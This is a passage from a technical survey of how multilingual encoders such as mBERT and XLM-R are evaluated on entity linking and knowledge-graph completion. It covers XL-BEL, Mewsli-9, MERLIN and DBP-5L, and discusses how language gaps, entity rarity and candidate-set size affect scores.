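$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i), f(\bar{x}_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x_j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp\big(\cos(f(x_i), f(x_j))/\tau\big)},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the copy of $x_i$, $\mathcal{N}_i$ holds the other strings in the batch and their copies, and $\tau$ is a constant (0.2 for single words) that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The whole procedure takes less than a minute on two graphics cards.

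Liu and colleagues argue that the procedure exposes knowledge the original model already had, so it would still count as a test of that model. In a good experiment to support this, they replaced the words with random strings of letters and digits, which carry no meaning. BERT's correlation with the human ratings still rose from 0.267 to 0.481, compared with 0.556 for real words. Adding more than 10,000 to 20,000 training strings didn't help. Real words did better than random strings, so the content of the strings plays some part, but most of the gain comes from rearranging what BERT had already learned.

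Calibrated vectors are especially good at matching names that look alike. On NCBI-disease, an English linking test built from scientific papers, Mirror-BERT raised BERT's score from 67.6 to 87.2 percent. A version of BERT trained on medical articles reached 90.9 percent after calibration, close to the 92.0 percent of SapBERT, which had learned from more than 10 million UMLS synonyms. On COMETA, which comes from online health forums, the same calibrated model scored 60.3 percent against SapBERT's 65.9. Forum users write "HCQ" or "Plaquenil" for hydroxychloroquine, and these names can't be matched by spelling. The same weakness should appear wherever a mention and its English name share no letters, as is normal in Thai or Korean.

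### XL-BEL after calibration

In the *Prix-LM* tests, Zhou and colleagues briefly trained XLM-R base and mBERT on frequent English words, using a method called Mirror-BERT. They did the same before running XL-BEL. The table compares the resulting P@1 scores with those of the models as released.

| Language | XLM-R base, as released | XLM-R large, as released | XLM-R base, calibrated | mBERT, calibrated |
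|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| Spanish | 0.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.1 |
| Turkish | 0.4 | 11.8 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| German | 0.0 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| Russian | 0.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Thai | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Japanese | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Korean | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Chinese | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Less than a minute of calibration on non-medical words raised XLM-R base from 1.0 to 75.4 percent in English, above the large model, so its earlier score was a poor measure of its knowledge. The gap between English and Thai grew from 1.0 to 72.2 points. Some of this difference already existed, but it didn't show while English also scored near zero. Calibration raised the English score and left languages in other scripts near zero.

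Training on an unrelated task can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues tested a copy of XLM-R large trained to answer English questions from SQuAD. It scored 31.4 percent on XL-BEL in Spanish, compared with 20.7 for the model as released. Its English score barely changed, so the gap between the two languages shrank by nine points without any medical training.

The order of the languages doesn't follow the amount of training text. Turkish has the least text of the ten in XLM-R's corpus, yet it comes third. The three best languages after English all use the Latin alphabet, and their medical terms often resemble the English ones, so the calibrated encoders may be doing much of their matching by comparing spellings. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula with no built-in knowledge of any language, averages 19.7 percent over the ten languages in Wang and colleagues' tests, while the calibrated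 encoders average 16.3 and 16.9. The setups differ somewhat, and generous treatment of ties may help a keyword method, but an encoder that can't beat BM25 has not shown much knowledge of medical concepts.

Calibrating with English words may favour English. Zhou and colleagues chose them for simplicity and note that words from the test languages might work better. Even those might not close the gap. When Liu and colleagues calibrated mBERT with each language's own frequent words, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.105 to 0.358 in English and from 0.261 to 0.501 in Chinese. In Estonian it rose only from 0.094 to 0.134, and in Arabic it didn't improve. Calibration works best where the encoder was already strong. For a fair comparison, testers should calibrate in each language and report the scores with and without calibration.

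### Telugu, Lao and Marathi

The main evidence on languages with little text still comes from *Prix-LM*, which tests Telugu, Lao and Marathi. The model has to match a mention in one of these languages to an English Wikipedia page, so the mention and the page always differ in both language and script. Zhou and colleagues again calibrated the encoders before the test.

| P@1 after calibration | Telugu | Lao | Marathi |
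|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 2.1% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| mBERT | 3.2% | 8.0% | 0.1% |

These scores are low enough to justify the word "fail". They are also so close to zero that the differences between them are of limited use. The best result in the table, mBERT's 8.0 percent in Lao, can hardly come from knowledge of Lao, because mBERT was not trained on the language. It more likely comes from mentions that contain Latin letters or digits, since a model can match those characters without interpreting the rest of the name. A tester could check this by scoring such mentions separately.

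The same encoder reached 21.0 percent on the Marathi items after training on DBpedia facts, so the items are hard but not impossible. The 0.1 percent result therefore reflects the two models without that training rather than a flaw in the test.

The results on this set don't suggest that languages with little text do worse than other languages in a foreign script. XLM-R scored higher on it in Lao and Telugu than on XL-BEL in Chinese (1.4 percent), although Chinese has far more training text. This comparison is loose because the two tests have different candidates and subject matter, but it does show that their scores can't be combined to prove that failure is worst where text is scarcest.

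### What the test leaves out

Name matching ignores the sentence around a mention. XL-BEL includes that sentence, but Liu and colleagues followed earlier work and didn't use it, because context can easily distort the vector of a medical name. Wang and colleagues confirmed the problem on EMEA, a set of sentences from the European Medicines Agency. Multilingual SapBERT is trained to match names, and when they gave it the surrounding text along with the mention, P@1 fell from 55.2 to 5.3 percent.

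XL-BEL also makes context look less necessary than it is. Wang and colleagues found that the same wording refers to more than one concept within the benchmark for 30.9 percent of mentions in EMEA and 0.7 percent in XL-BEL. XL-BEL keeps only one example of each wording per language, so an ambiguous word can hardly appear twice. The few cases they found are probably strings that occur in two languages. A high score on XL-BEL therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell a cold temperature from a common cold.

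Each of the ten test sets is also a separate random draw from a different Wikipedia, so the sets are not translations of each other. The 1,000 items cover 908 distinct concepts in German but only 694 in Turkish. If the Turkish draw contains more common diseases, or repeats a few easy concepts, the Turkish score rises for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests such differences can be large. They translated the mentions into English with ArgosTranslate, an open-source translation program, and gave them to the English version of SapBERT. The model scored 78.7 percent on the original English items, 89.2 percent on the translated Chinese items, and 8.7 percent on the translated Japanese items. The Chinese result is such an outlier that someone should replicate it. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the form of the Chinese terms, which are often compounds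 that translate piece by piece into the standard English name.

If they are right, the Chinese items are easier than the English ones for a system that can translate them. XLM-R's score of 1.4 percent on the Chinese items would then reflect a failure to connect Chinese with English and have little to do with medical knowledge. A tester can reduce the problem by scoring only the concepts that occur in both languages being compared, but this makes the test smaller.

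### XL-BEL scores in 2026

BioELX, the system that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, averages 53.8 percent over the benchmark's ten languages, up from 35.6 for the best earlier system, but the benchmark is still far from solved. The system's first stage is a name matcher, a multilingual SapBERT further trained on 3.8 million names in 597 languages from Wikidata. To prevent the model from memorising answers, the team removed every name that exactly matched a test mention. In the second stage, a reranker, which is a large language model trained to judge how well a text fits a query, uses the sentence containing the mention to reorder the 64 best candidates.

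| P@1 on XL-BEL | English | Spanish | Turkish | Russian | German | Thai | Chinese | Korean | Japanese | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 89.9 | 63.7 | 54.5 | 49.5 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 35.4 | 32.6 | 31.0 |
| Both stages | 91.2 | 69.6 | 60.3 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 48.6 | 44.5 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 35.9 |

English still leads the average of the other nine languages by more than 41 points, but the order of those nine has changed. Thai, which has no names in UMLS, now scores higher than Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Finnish. The best earlier Thai score was 21.5 percent. Finnish is last despite its Latin script.

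The reranker can only choose among the candidates it receives from the first stage. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the 64 candidates included the right concept for 70.7 percent of mentions on average. The reranker could not have linked the other 29 percent correctly, however well it used the surrounding sentence.

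## Measuring entity linking in running text

In a Serbian news article, a coach says his team had to beat Italy at the European Championship. The right entry for "Italy" is the national basketball team, but the name alone would normally mean the country. Tests of linking in running text therefore also give the model the words around the mention.

### Two encoders and 20 million entities

Botha, Shan and Gillick (2020), in *Entity Linking in 100 Languages*, built a linker from two encoders, both initialized from the first four of mBERT's twelve layers. The mention encoder takes up to 64 tokens: the document's title, the mention between two markers, and the words on either side of it. The entity encoder takes a short description of an entity, usually the first sentence of its Wikipedia page. Each encoder outputs a vector of 300 numbers, and the linker ranks entities by the cosine similarity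 of their vectors to the mention's.

The candidates are the 19,666,787 Wikidata entries that have a Wikipedia page in at least one language. Each has a single description, normally in the language whose pages mention the entity most. Sí Ràdio, a defunct Valencian radio station, has pages in Catalan, Spanish and French, and the linker uses the Catalan description. The station has no English page, so a linker restricted to the English Wikipedia could not find it. Botha and colleagues consider that restriction inequitable.

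The model trains on 650,975,498 Wikipedia links in 104 languages, each pairing a mention with an entity. It learns to score the right entity above the others in the same batch. Botha and colleagues added two training tasks to help with rare entities. In one, the entity encoder learns to match descriptions of the same entity in different languages. In the other, the model trains on wrong answers that an earlier version ranked highly. Each entity can appear as a wrong answer at most ten times for each time it appears as the right one, so that rare entities don't appear almost only as wrong answers.

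With that much labelled data, the test measures how well an mBERT-based linker can do in each language after training on the task, rather than mBERT's off-the-shelf performance.

### Scores by language on Mewsli-9

Botha and colleagues tested the linker on Mewsli-9, a dataset of 289,087 mentions in nine languages that they made from links in Wikinews articles. Eleven percent of its 82,162 distinct entities have no English Wikipedia page. That share is 25 percent in Japanese and 2 percent in Tamil, so an English-only knowledge base would lower the highest possible score far more in Japanese than in Tamil.

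Their baseline is an alias table, which records how often each string links to each entity in Wikipedia and always predicts the most frequent one. It uses no neural network and ignores the context. The table below gives P@1 for both methods. The link counts come from *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (De Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which extracted them from a nearly identical copy of Wikipedia.

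| Language | Wikipedia links (millions) | Mentions in Mewsli-9 | Distinct entities | Alias table | Two encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 134.5 | 80,242 | 38,697 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| German | 60.6 | 65,592 | 23,086 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Japanese | 46.0 | 34,463 | 13,663 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 37.7 | 56,716 | 22,077 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Arabic | 10.3 | 7,367 | 2,232 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Serbian | 7.0 | 35,669 | 4,332 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
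| Turkish | 5.7 | 5,811 | 2,630 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Persian | 5.6 | 535 | 385 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Tamil | 1.1 | 2,692 | 1,041 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

English has the most training links but the lowest score, so these results show no sign of a gap in its favour. Tamil has less than a hundredth as many links and scores a point higher, a difference close to what chance alone could produce with 2,692 mentions.

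However, differences between the test sets could hide a gap between languages. De Cao and colleagues point out that English and German have the most entities as well as the most training data, so a mention in those languages could plausibly refer to more entities. The Serbian articles mention each entity about eight times on average, compared with twice in English. If those are mostly well-known names, the Serbian test is easier. The alias table also scores higher in Serbian (0.87) than in English (0.79), which suggests the same.

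De Cao and colleagues note that Mewsli-9 contains no low-resource languages. To cover more languages, Botha and colleagues held out 1,000 Wikipedia mentions in each of their 104 languages. Their linker beat the alias table in every language and had reasonable accuracy even where training links were scarce. They caution that the task may not be equally hard in every language. The held-out mentions also come from the same source as the training data, which makes them easier to link than mentions in news.

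### Scores by how often an entity occurs

Botha and colleagues then regrouped the same answers by the number of training links to the correct entity, counted over all languages together.

| Training links to the entity | Mentions | Share of mentions | P@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,198 | 1.1% | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 1 to 9 | 6,564 | 2.3% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 10 to 99 | 32,371 | 11.2% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
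| 100 to 999 | 66,232 | 22.9% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 78,519 | 27.2% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 or more | 102,203 | 35.4% | 0.94 | 0.99 |

P@1 falls from 0.94 for the most frequent entities to 0.08 for entities absent from the linker's training data. That 86-point drop is far larger than the widest gap between languages, which is six points.

Both results can hold because a language's score is a weighted average. If $w_{l,b}$ is the share of language $l$'s mentions that fall in frequency group $b$, and $a_{l,b}$ is the accuracy on them, then

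$$P_l = \sum_b w_{l,b}\,a_{l,b}.$$

Languages with a similar mix of common and rare entities will get similar scores if accuracy depends mainly on frequency. Over 60 percent of the mentions in Mewsli-9 refer to entities with at least 1,000 training links, and only 3.4 percent to entities with fewer than ten. If the mentions on a local news site divided 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 percent over the first five rows of the table, the linker would score 0.73 there instead of 0.89, with the same accuracy in each row. A study that compared this site with English Wikinews would report a language gap of about 15 points, although the linker was no worse at the language.

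How visible this is depends on the type of average. The micro average, which weights every mention equally, is 0.89, while the macro average over frequency groups, which weights every group equally, is 0.70. If the linker had got every never-seen entity right, the micro average would have risen by one point and the macro average by fifteen. A macro average can also be taken over the nine languages, which gives 0.90, so readers have to check which groups a paper has averaged over.

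The micro average can hide a large difference between linker designs. Botha and colleagues compared the entity encoder with a lookup table that holds a separate learned vector for each entity, and so can't find an entity that has no training links. On held-out mentions, the encoder's Recall@100 was only 0.018 higher by the micro average but 0.312 higher by the macro average over frequency groups.

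A study of language gaps would ideally report accuracy for each language at each level of frequency, but Mewsli-9 is too small for this in some languages. It has 535 Persian mentions, and about 3 percent of mentions overall fall in the two rarest groups, so a tester might have fewer than 20 rare Persian items.

### Generating the name instead of searching for it

mGENRE, the system that De Cao and colleagues built, contains an encoder but also a decoder, which writes out the name of the entity piece by piece. It starts from mBART, a model that had learned to reconstruct damaged text in 125 languages, and trains further on about 735 million Wikipedia links in 105 languages. A tree of 89 million permitted names stops it from writing one that doesn't exist. The name can be in any language. For a Spanish mention of Dawson College in Montreal, which has no Spanish page, mGENRE wrote the French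 title, "Collège Dawson".

mGENRE raised P@1 on Mewsli-9 to 90.6 percent. It scored 93.8 in Tamil and 87.2 in English, so Tamil's lead grew. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) still lists it as the best system on the benchmark.

De Cao and colleagues report that mGENRE correctly links 22.1 percent of mentions of never-seen entities, against 8.0 percent for the two encoders, because it can copy or translate a name. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each system's never-seen group depends on its own training data. mGENRE's group has 1,244 mentions and the encoders' has 3,198, so the systems get a similar number right, roughly 275 and 255. For all entities with fewer than ten training links, mGENRE gets about 43 percent right and the encoders about 42. A fair comparison would use one fixed set of rare mentions for both systems.

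On the older TAC-KBP2015 test, mGENRE scored 86.3 percent in Spanish and 64.6 percent in Chinese. The gap disappeared when De Cao and colleagues restricted the answers to likely candidates, which raised the scores to 86.5 and 86.6. They had trained the model on traditional Chinese characters, while the test uses simplified ones, and adding simplified names to the candidate list accounted for about five points of the improvement. Most of the rest came from expanding the list with mentions that occur in the test's own training set but never in Wikipedia.

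### Languages without labelled links

De Cao and colleagues imitated languages with no labelled data by training versions of mGENRE on links in the nine Mewsli-9 languages and testing them on seven others, including French, Polish and Chinese. These seven are zero-shot languages, but mBART had seen text in all of them. Models trained the usual way scored about 40 percent. A version that adds up the probabilities of an entity's names in all the training languages reached 65.9 percent, with 73.4 in French and 52.8 in Chinese. This method lowered scores by a point or two in the languages with training links.

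Schumacher, Mayfield and Dredze (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Multi-Lingual Entity Linking*, did a similar experiment with XLM-R. They trained a ranker on English examples and tested it in Spanish, Chinese, Persian and Russian. For each mention, the ranker chose from a short list of entities with names in the same language. F1 was 0.02 to 0.10 lower than when they trained in the test language, a drop they describe as not large. The size of the drop depends on the measure. In Chinese, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.75, but micro-averaged precision fell from 0.67 to 0.37.

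Their baseline is the closest to a test of an off-the-shelf encoder on mentions in context. It matches names as the XL-BEL test does, but XLM-R reads each mention in its sentence and compares it only with the candidates on the short list. Its F1 in Chinese was 0.80, higher than the English-trained ranker's, but its micro-averaged precision was 0.24. On XL-BEL, XLM-R could barely link Chinese medical names to English ones, so much of the difference between the two tests probably comes from the short list and the Chinese names on it. Mentions also vary in difficulty between languages. In the Persian development data, 54.5 percent of mentions were identical to the entity's name, compared with 21.1 percent in Spanish.

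### MERLIN

The newest multilingual test, MERLIN (Ramamoorthy, Shah and colleagues, 2025), consists of BBC headlines and their pictures. It has 1,000 headlines in each of Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese, with 7,287 mentions of about 2,500 entities. The headlines average eleven words, so they offer little context. Three people labelled each headline, and a majority vote decided the final labels.

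MERLIN's test leaves out 456 mentions in Tamil and 112 in Japanese because the annotators could not find a Wikidata entry for them. This probably inflates the Tamil scores, since the omitted mentions are likely to include obscure entities. All the remaining entities have English Wikipedia pages, so MERLIN also can't measure performance on entities without one, which make up 11 percent of the entities in Mewsli-9.

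*Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) compared systems on MERLIN. The table gives the percentage of mentions for which each system produced exactly the right English Wikipedia title.

| System | Kind of model | Hindi | Indonesian | Japanese | Tamil | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGENRE | encoder and decoder, text only | 59.4 | 84.3 | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.7 |
| CulturalPangea | generative, text and images | 77.0 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
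| Qwen3-VL 8B with reasoning and search | generative, text and images | 87.0 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 | 88.6 |

None of the three is only an encoder. The best system is a vision-language model that searches the English Wikipedia, reads the results and searches again if necessary. Its search engine uses a multilingual encoder to find the titles and descriptions closest to the query.

mGENRE has a gap of 25 points between Indonesian and Hindi, and its Tamil score is about 26 points below the one on Mewsli-9. Part of the reason may be the way testers ran it. Ramamoorthy and colleagues allowed mGENRE to write only English titles, although its training had taught it to answer in the language of the text where possible. That probably favours the two languages in Latin script. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' own scores for mGENRE are up to six points lower than those in the table, with a similar gap of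 23 points between Indonesian and Hindi.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also translated the headlines into English and repeated the tests on the mentions still present after translation. The score of a linker built on Llama 2, a language model trained mostly on English, rose from 33.6 to 80.2 percent for Tamil but fell from 86.3 to 81.7 percent for Japanese. For Tamil, then, the main obstacle was reading the headlines, not a lack of information about the entities.

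Requiring an exact title also affects comparisons between systems. When Pengpun and colleagues accepted titles that redirect to the right page, CulturalPangea's average rose by 4.5 points and their own system's by 1.6, so their system's lead shrank from 7.8 points to 4.9. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025), which introduced CulturalPangea, reports MERLIN scores at four levels of strictness, from the exact title to longer answers that contain the name.

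### Rare entities in MERLIN

Pengpun and colleagues define rarity in 15 ways, including page views, the number of facts in Wikidata and the number of languages with a Wikipedia article. For each measure, they make a slice of the 5 percent of entities that score lowest. CulturalPangea's accuracy is 81.1 percent on the whole test and 41.2 to 65.7 percent on these slices. That is a drop of 15.4 to 39.9 percentage points, or a relative loss of 19 to 49 percent. The paper prints the percentage-point drops with percent signs.

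The slices share only 37 percent of their entities on average, so the choice of measure matters. For example, India's 2016 withdrawal of banknotes has only 11 statements in Wikidata, but a test based on page views would count it as common because its English article had 36,000 views in 90 days.

The best 2026 system still loses 16.8 to 30.7 points on the same slices. Reasoning without search did not significantly change accuracy on rare entities, but adding search to the reasoning model raised accuracy by 18.8 points on entities with articles in few languages. In 72 percent of the remaining errors, the search never returned the right entity. That share was 76.8 percent for Hindi, Tamil and Japanese and 62.5 percent for the two languages in Latin script, so the multilingual encoder in the search step remains a weak point.

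Language gaps can look different on rare entities. CulturalPangea scores nine points higher in Japanese than in Hindi on the whole test, but about 42 percent in both languages on the least-viewed entities. Subsets like this have only about 70 mentions per language, so a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about six points. They are large enough to show that rarity affects scores, but too small to rank the languages.

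### Large language models and historical texts

MERLIN has no result for an encoder by itself, but Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026) give one for historical texts in *It's All About the Confidence*. They compared BELA, which has the same two-part design as Botha's linker but is built on XLM-R, with mGENRE and two 2024 language models not trained for the task, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The test set was MHERCL, a collection of sentences from old music periodicals.

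| F1 on MHERCL | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| BELA (encoders only) | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| mGENRE | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| BELA with Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The language models are well ahead of BELA in English and about level with it in Italian. The best result comes from combining the two, with BELA proposing candidates and a language model picking one or rejecting them all. The option to reject matters because 29 percent of the mentions have no Wikidata entry, and a linker that always returns its nearest candidate gets all of those wrong. On the same sentences, the gap between English and Italian is 10 points for mGENRE, 13 for Llama and zero for the combination.

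On NewsEye, a set of old newspapers, the best version of the combination reached 0.66 in French, 0.56 in German, 0.52 in Swedish and 0.51 in Finnish. Santini and colleagues suggest that the Nordic scores are lower because the languages are complex and there is less training data for them. But MELHISSA, an older system trained on historical newspapers, had its best score in Finnish (0.65) and its worst in French (0.54), so the Finnish items themselves can't be especially hard. The language model Santini and colleagues used for Finnish also had 8 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for French and German, so the Finnish gap may partly come from the difference in models.

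Some of the errors are in the reference labels. Santini and colleagues checked 100 answers scored as wrong across their four datasets and found that 18 were correct. Most of the 18 were for mentions that the annotators had marked as missing from Wikidata, especially in NewsEye. Wikidata has grown since the annotation, so a tester has to record which version the labels refer to. A language whose coverage has grown quickly will have more outdated labels than English.

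## Measuring knowledge-graph completion

Unlike entity linking, which starts from a mention in a text, knowledge-graph completion starts from a stored fact with one part missing, such as {Nintendo, industry, ?}. The usual multilingual test is DBP-5L. Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Multilingual Knowledge Graph Completion via Ensemble Knowledge Transfer* (2020), building it from five language editions of DBpedia. They started with entities present in all five and added the facts around them step by step. All five graphs use the same list of relations, so "capital" has the same identifier in Greek as in English.

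### From a hidden object to a score

The test has four steps:

1. Divide the facts in each language. Chen and colleagues used about 60 percent for training and 30 percent for tuning, and kept the rest for the test.
2. Hide the object of each test fact and have the model score every entity in that language's graph as a possible answer.
3. Remove the other known answers from the ranked list, which is called filtering.
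4. Note the rank of the correct answer, and calculate Hits@1 and MRR over all the questions.

Papers differ on which answers they remove in the third step. Chen and colleagues remove only those that occur in the training facts. *Joint Completion and Alignment of Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Chakrabarti, Singh and colleagues, 2022) also removes those in the test facts. Suppose the test facts include two of Nintendo's industries. A model that ranks them first and second gets one of the two questions wrong if only training answers are removed, but gets both right if test answers are removed too.

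The five graphs differ greatly in size. The numbers of training and test facts in the table come from *Conditional Diffusion Guided Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Domain Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026).

| Language | Entities | Relations | Training facts | Test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,996 | 831 | 48,652 | 7,464 |
| French | 13,176 | 178 | 30,139 | 4,171 |
| Spanish | 12,382 | 144 | 33,036 | 4,810 |
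| Japanese | 11,805 | 128 | 17,979 | 2,162 |
| Greek | 5,231 | 111 | 8,670 | 1,017 |

### Vectors from the graph and vectors from names

The classic methods learn a vector for each entity and each relation from the training facts. TransE, one of the oldest, treats a relation as a step from one point to another. Adding the vector for "capital" to the vector for England should lead to a point near London, so the score of a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$ is

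$$\mathrm{score}(s,r,o) = -\lVert \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{o}\rVert.$$

To train TransE, a program takes a true fact, swaps its subject or object for a random entity, and adjusts the vectors until the true fact scores higher than the false one by a set margin. TransE doesn't use entity names. An entity that occurs in no training fact keeps its random starting vector, and an entity from a new language has no vector, so TransE can't predict facts about either.

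An encoder can turn any name into a vector. Hou and colleagues join the names of the subject and the relation into one string and average its token vectors. They then search the candidate names for the closest vector, as in the name-matching test for entity linking. But two entities with the same name get the same vector, so the encoder can't tell them apart.

Before using mBERT and XLM-R as baselines, Hou and colleagues trained them for ten rounds on the training facts of the five DBP-5L languages, to bring each object's vector closer to that of its subject and relation. The learning rate they state, 10⁻⁸, is thousands of times smaller than the one Song, He and colleagues (2024) used to train XLM-R for the same task in *Multilingual Knowledge Graph Completion from Pretrained Language Models with Knowledge Constraints*. Unless that figure is a misprint, the training can hardly have changed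 the encoders.

### mBERT and XLM-R in 22 languages

The table shows Hits@1 for 13 of the 22 languages in Hou and colleagues' extension of DBP-5L, which they built by Chen's procedure.

| Language | Entities in the test | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | 2,717 | 16.4 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| English | 5,984 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Spanish | 4,101 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
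| German | 4,059 | 14.1 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| French | 4,436 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Finnish | 2,582 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Russian | 2,887 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Greek | 1,082 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Chinese | 2,591 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Persian | 2,329 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Japanese | 2,569 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Esperanto | 963 | not tested | 8.2 | 16.8 |
| Volapük | 164 | 48.1 | not tested | not tested |

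mBERT beats both sizes of XLM-R almost everywhere, and its scores divide by script. Every language in Latin script scores at least 11.2, and every language in another script scores 9.4 or less. The second group includes Russian, Chinese and Japanese, which have plenty of training text. Asturian, a regional language of northern Spain, scores 13.9, close to Spanish. Many of its names for people and places are probably the same as the Spanish ones, so an encoder can make use of what it learned from Spanish.

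Hou and colleagues report that the encoders do about as well in the 15 zero-shot languages as in the five languages with training facts. mBERT in fact does slightly better in the zero-shot group, with an average of 12.8 against 11.2. The reason is the mix of scripts, since three of the 15 languages use a non-Latin script, compared with two of the five. Within each script the two groups are almost equal:

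| mBERT, average Hits@1 | Languages with training facts | Zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|
| Latin script | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| Other scripts | 6.9 | 6.5 |

Having training facts in a language therefore made no visible difference to the score for that language, as would be expected if training barely changed the model.

### Why Volapük scores 48 percent

Volapük, a language invented in the nineteenth century that almost nobody speaks, has by far the highest score in the study, three times the English score. The size of the test is a more likely reason than mBERT's training on the small Volapük Wikipedia, which can't explain so large a gap. How much test size affects the score depends on what the numbers 164 and 5,984 count.

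Hou and colleagues describe these counts as the number of entities in the test set, which fits best with a count of the different entities that occur in the test facts. The counts don't match the number of test facts in DBP-5L, which is 7,464 for English and 1,017 for Greek, or the full entity lists, which have 13,996 and 5,231 entries. The 1,017 Greek facts could easily involve 1,082 entities. Volapük leaves some doubt because 164 could also be a number of questions, since 79 correct answers out of 164 would give the 48.2 percent in their summary table.

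It is less clear whether the model chose from these entities or from a longer list. Hou and colleagues write that it searches the entity set of the language, and they cite the same counts to explain why the task is harder in some languages than in others. This suggests the counts are the sizes of the candidate sets. If so, comparing the encoders with TransE is unfair, because the TransE scores match those that Chen and colleagues published, and their method ranked the full lists.

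If the model had 164 candidates in Volapük and 5,984 in English, the published scores allow a rough estimate of the effect. mBERT's MRR in English is 17.7, only 2.5 points above its Hits@1. Those 2.5 points come from the 84.8 percent of questions it got wrong, so the reciprocal rank on those questions averages about 0.03. Now suppose the tester keeps the right answer and a random 163 of the 5,983 wrong ones. A right answer that ranked $r$ moves up to first place if none of the $r-1$ candidates above it remain, which happens with a probability of about

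$$\left(1-\frac{163}{5983}\right)^{r-1}.$$

If the missed English answers had all ranked about 34th, a candidate set as small as Volapük's would move 40 percent of them up to first place and raise the English score to 49 percent. If a few had ranked second and the others hundreds of places down, the score would rise only to about 20 percent. Volapük's smaller candidate set could therefore account for all of its lead or only a small part of it.

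mBERT scores six points lower in Greek than in English, even though it has fewer than a fifth as many candidates to choose from in Greek. Fewer candidates make the task easier, so the six-point gap understates the difference between the two languages.

### Adjusting ranks for chance

*On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) addresses this problem (link prediction is another name for completion). Scores are comparable, it argues, only if the experiments share a candidate set or the measure doesn't depend on the set's size. It proposes a measure of the second kind. A model that orders $N$ candidates at random puts the right answer at rank $(N+1)/2$ on average. If $\mathrm{MR}$ is the model's mean rank, the adjusted mean rank index is

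$$\mathrm{AMRI} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MR}-1}{\frac{N+1}{2}-1} = 1-\frac{2(\mathrm{MR}-1)}{N-1}.$$

The index is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0 when the model does no better than chance. A model that gives every candidate the same score also gets 0 if tied candidates share the average of their ranks.

Suppose a model's mean rank is 17 among 164 candidates in one language and 600 among 5,984 in another. Its adjusted mean rank index is about 0.80 in both languages (1 − 32/163 and 1 − 1,198/5,983), because on average it places the right answer about a tenth of the way down each list.

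*A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) derives the variance of a random rank among $N$ answers, $(N^2-1)/12$, so a tester can also check whether a result could be due to chance. With 100 questions in each language, both mean ranks in the example are about 14 standard deviations better than chance. The derivation allows $N$ to differ between questions, as it does when filtering removes more answers from some lists than from others.

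The same adjustment works for Hits@1 and MRR. It subtracts the score expected from random ranking and divides by the largest possible improvement over that score. Random ranking gives an expected Hits@1 of $1/N$ and an expected MRR of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i}$. The table shows mBERT's adjusted scores, again assuming that the counts are candidates.

| | Volapük, 164 candidates | English, 5,984 candidates |
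|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 by chance | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Hits@1, mBERT | 48.1 | 15.2 |
| Hits@1, adjusted | 47.8 | 15.2 |
| MRR by chance | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| MRR, mBERT | 49.1 | 17.7 |
| MRR, adjusted | 47.3 | 17.6 |

The adjustment changes almost nothing, because a random guess rarely comes first in either language. The English test is harder because it has more wrong answers that look plausible, and their number grows with the candidate set. Only the mean rank corrects for this, and Hou and colleagues did not publish it. The mean rank is also sensitive to outliers, since a single answer in 5,000th place adds 50 to the average over 100 questions.

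Testers who want to compare Hits@1 scores across languages should therefore use candidate sets of the same size. For each question, a program can draw a fixed number of wrong candidates at random, rank the right answer among them, and average the results over several draws.

### Greek ahead of English

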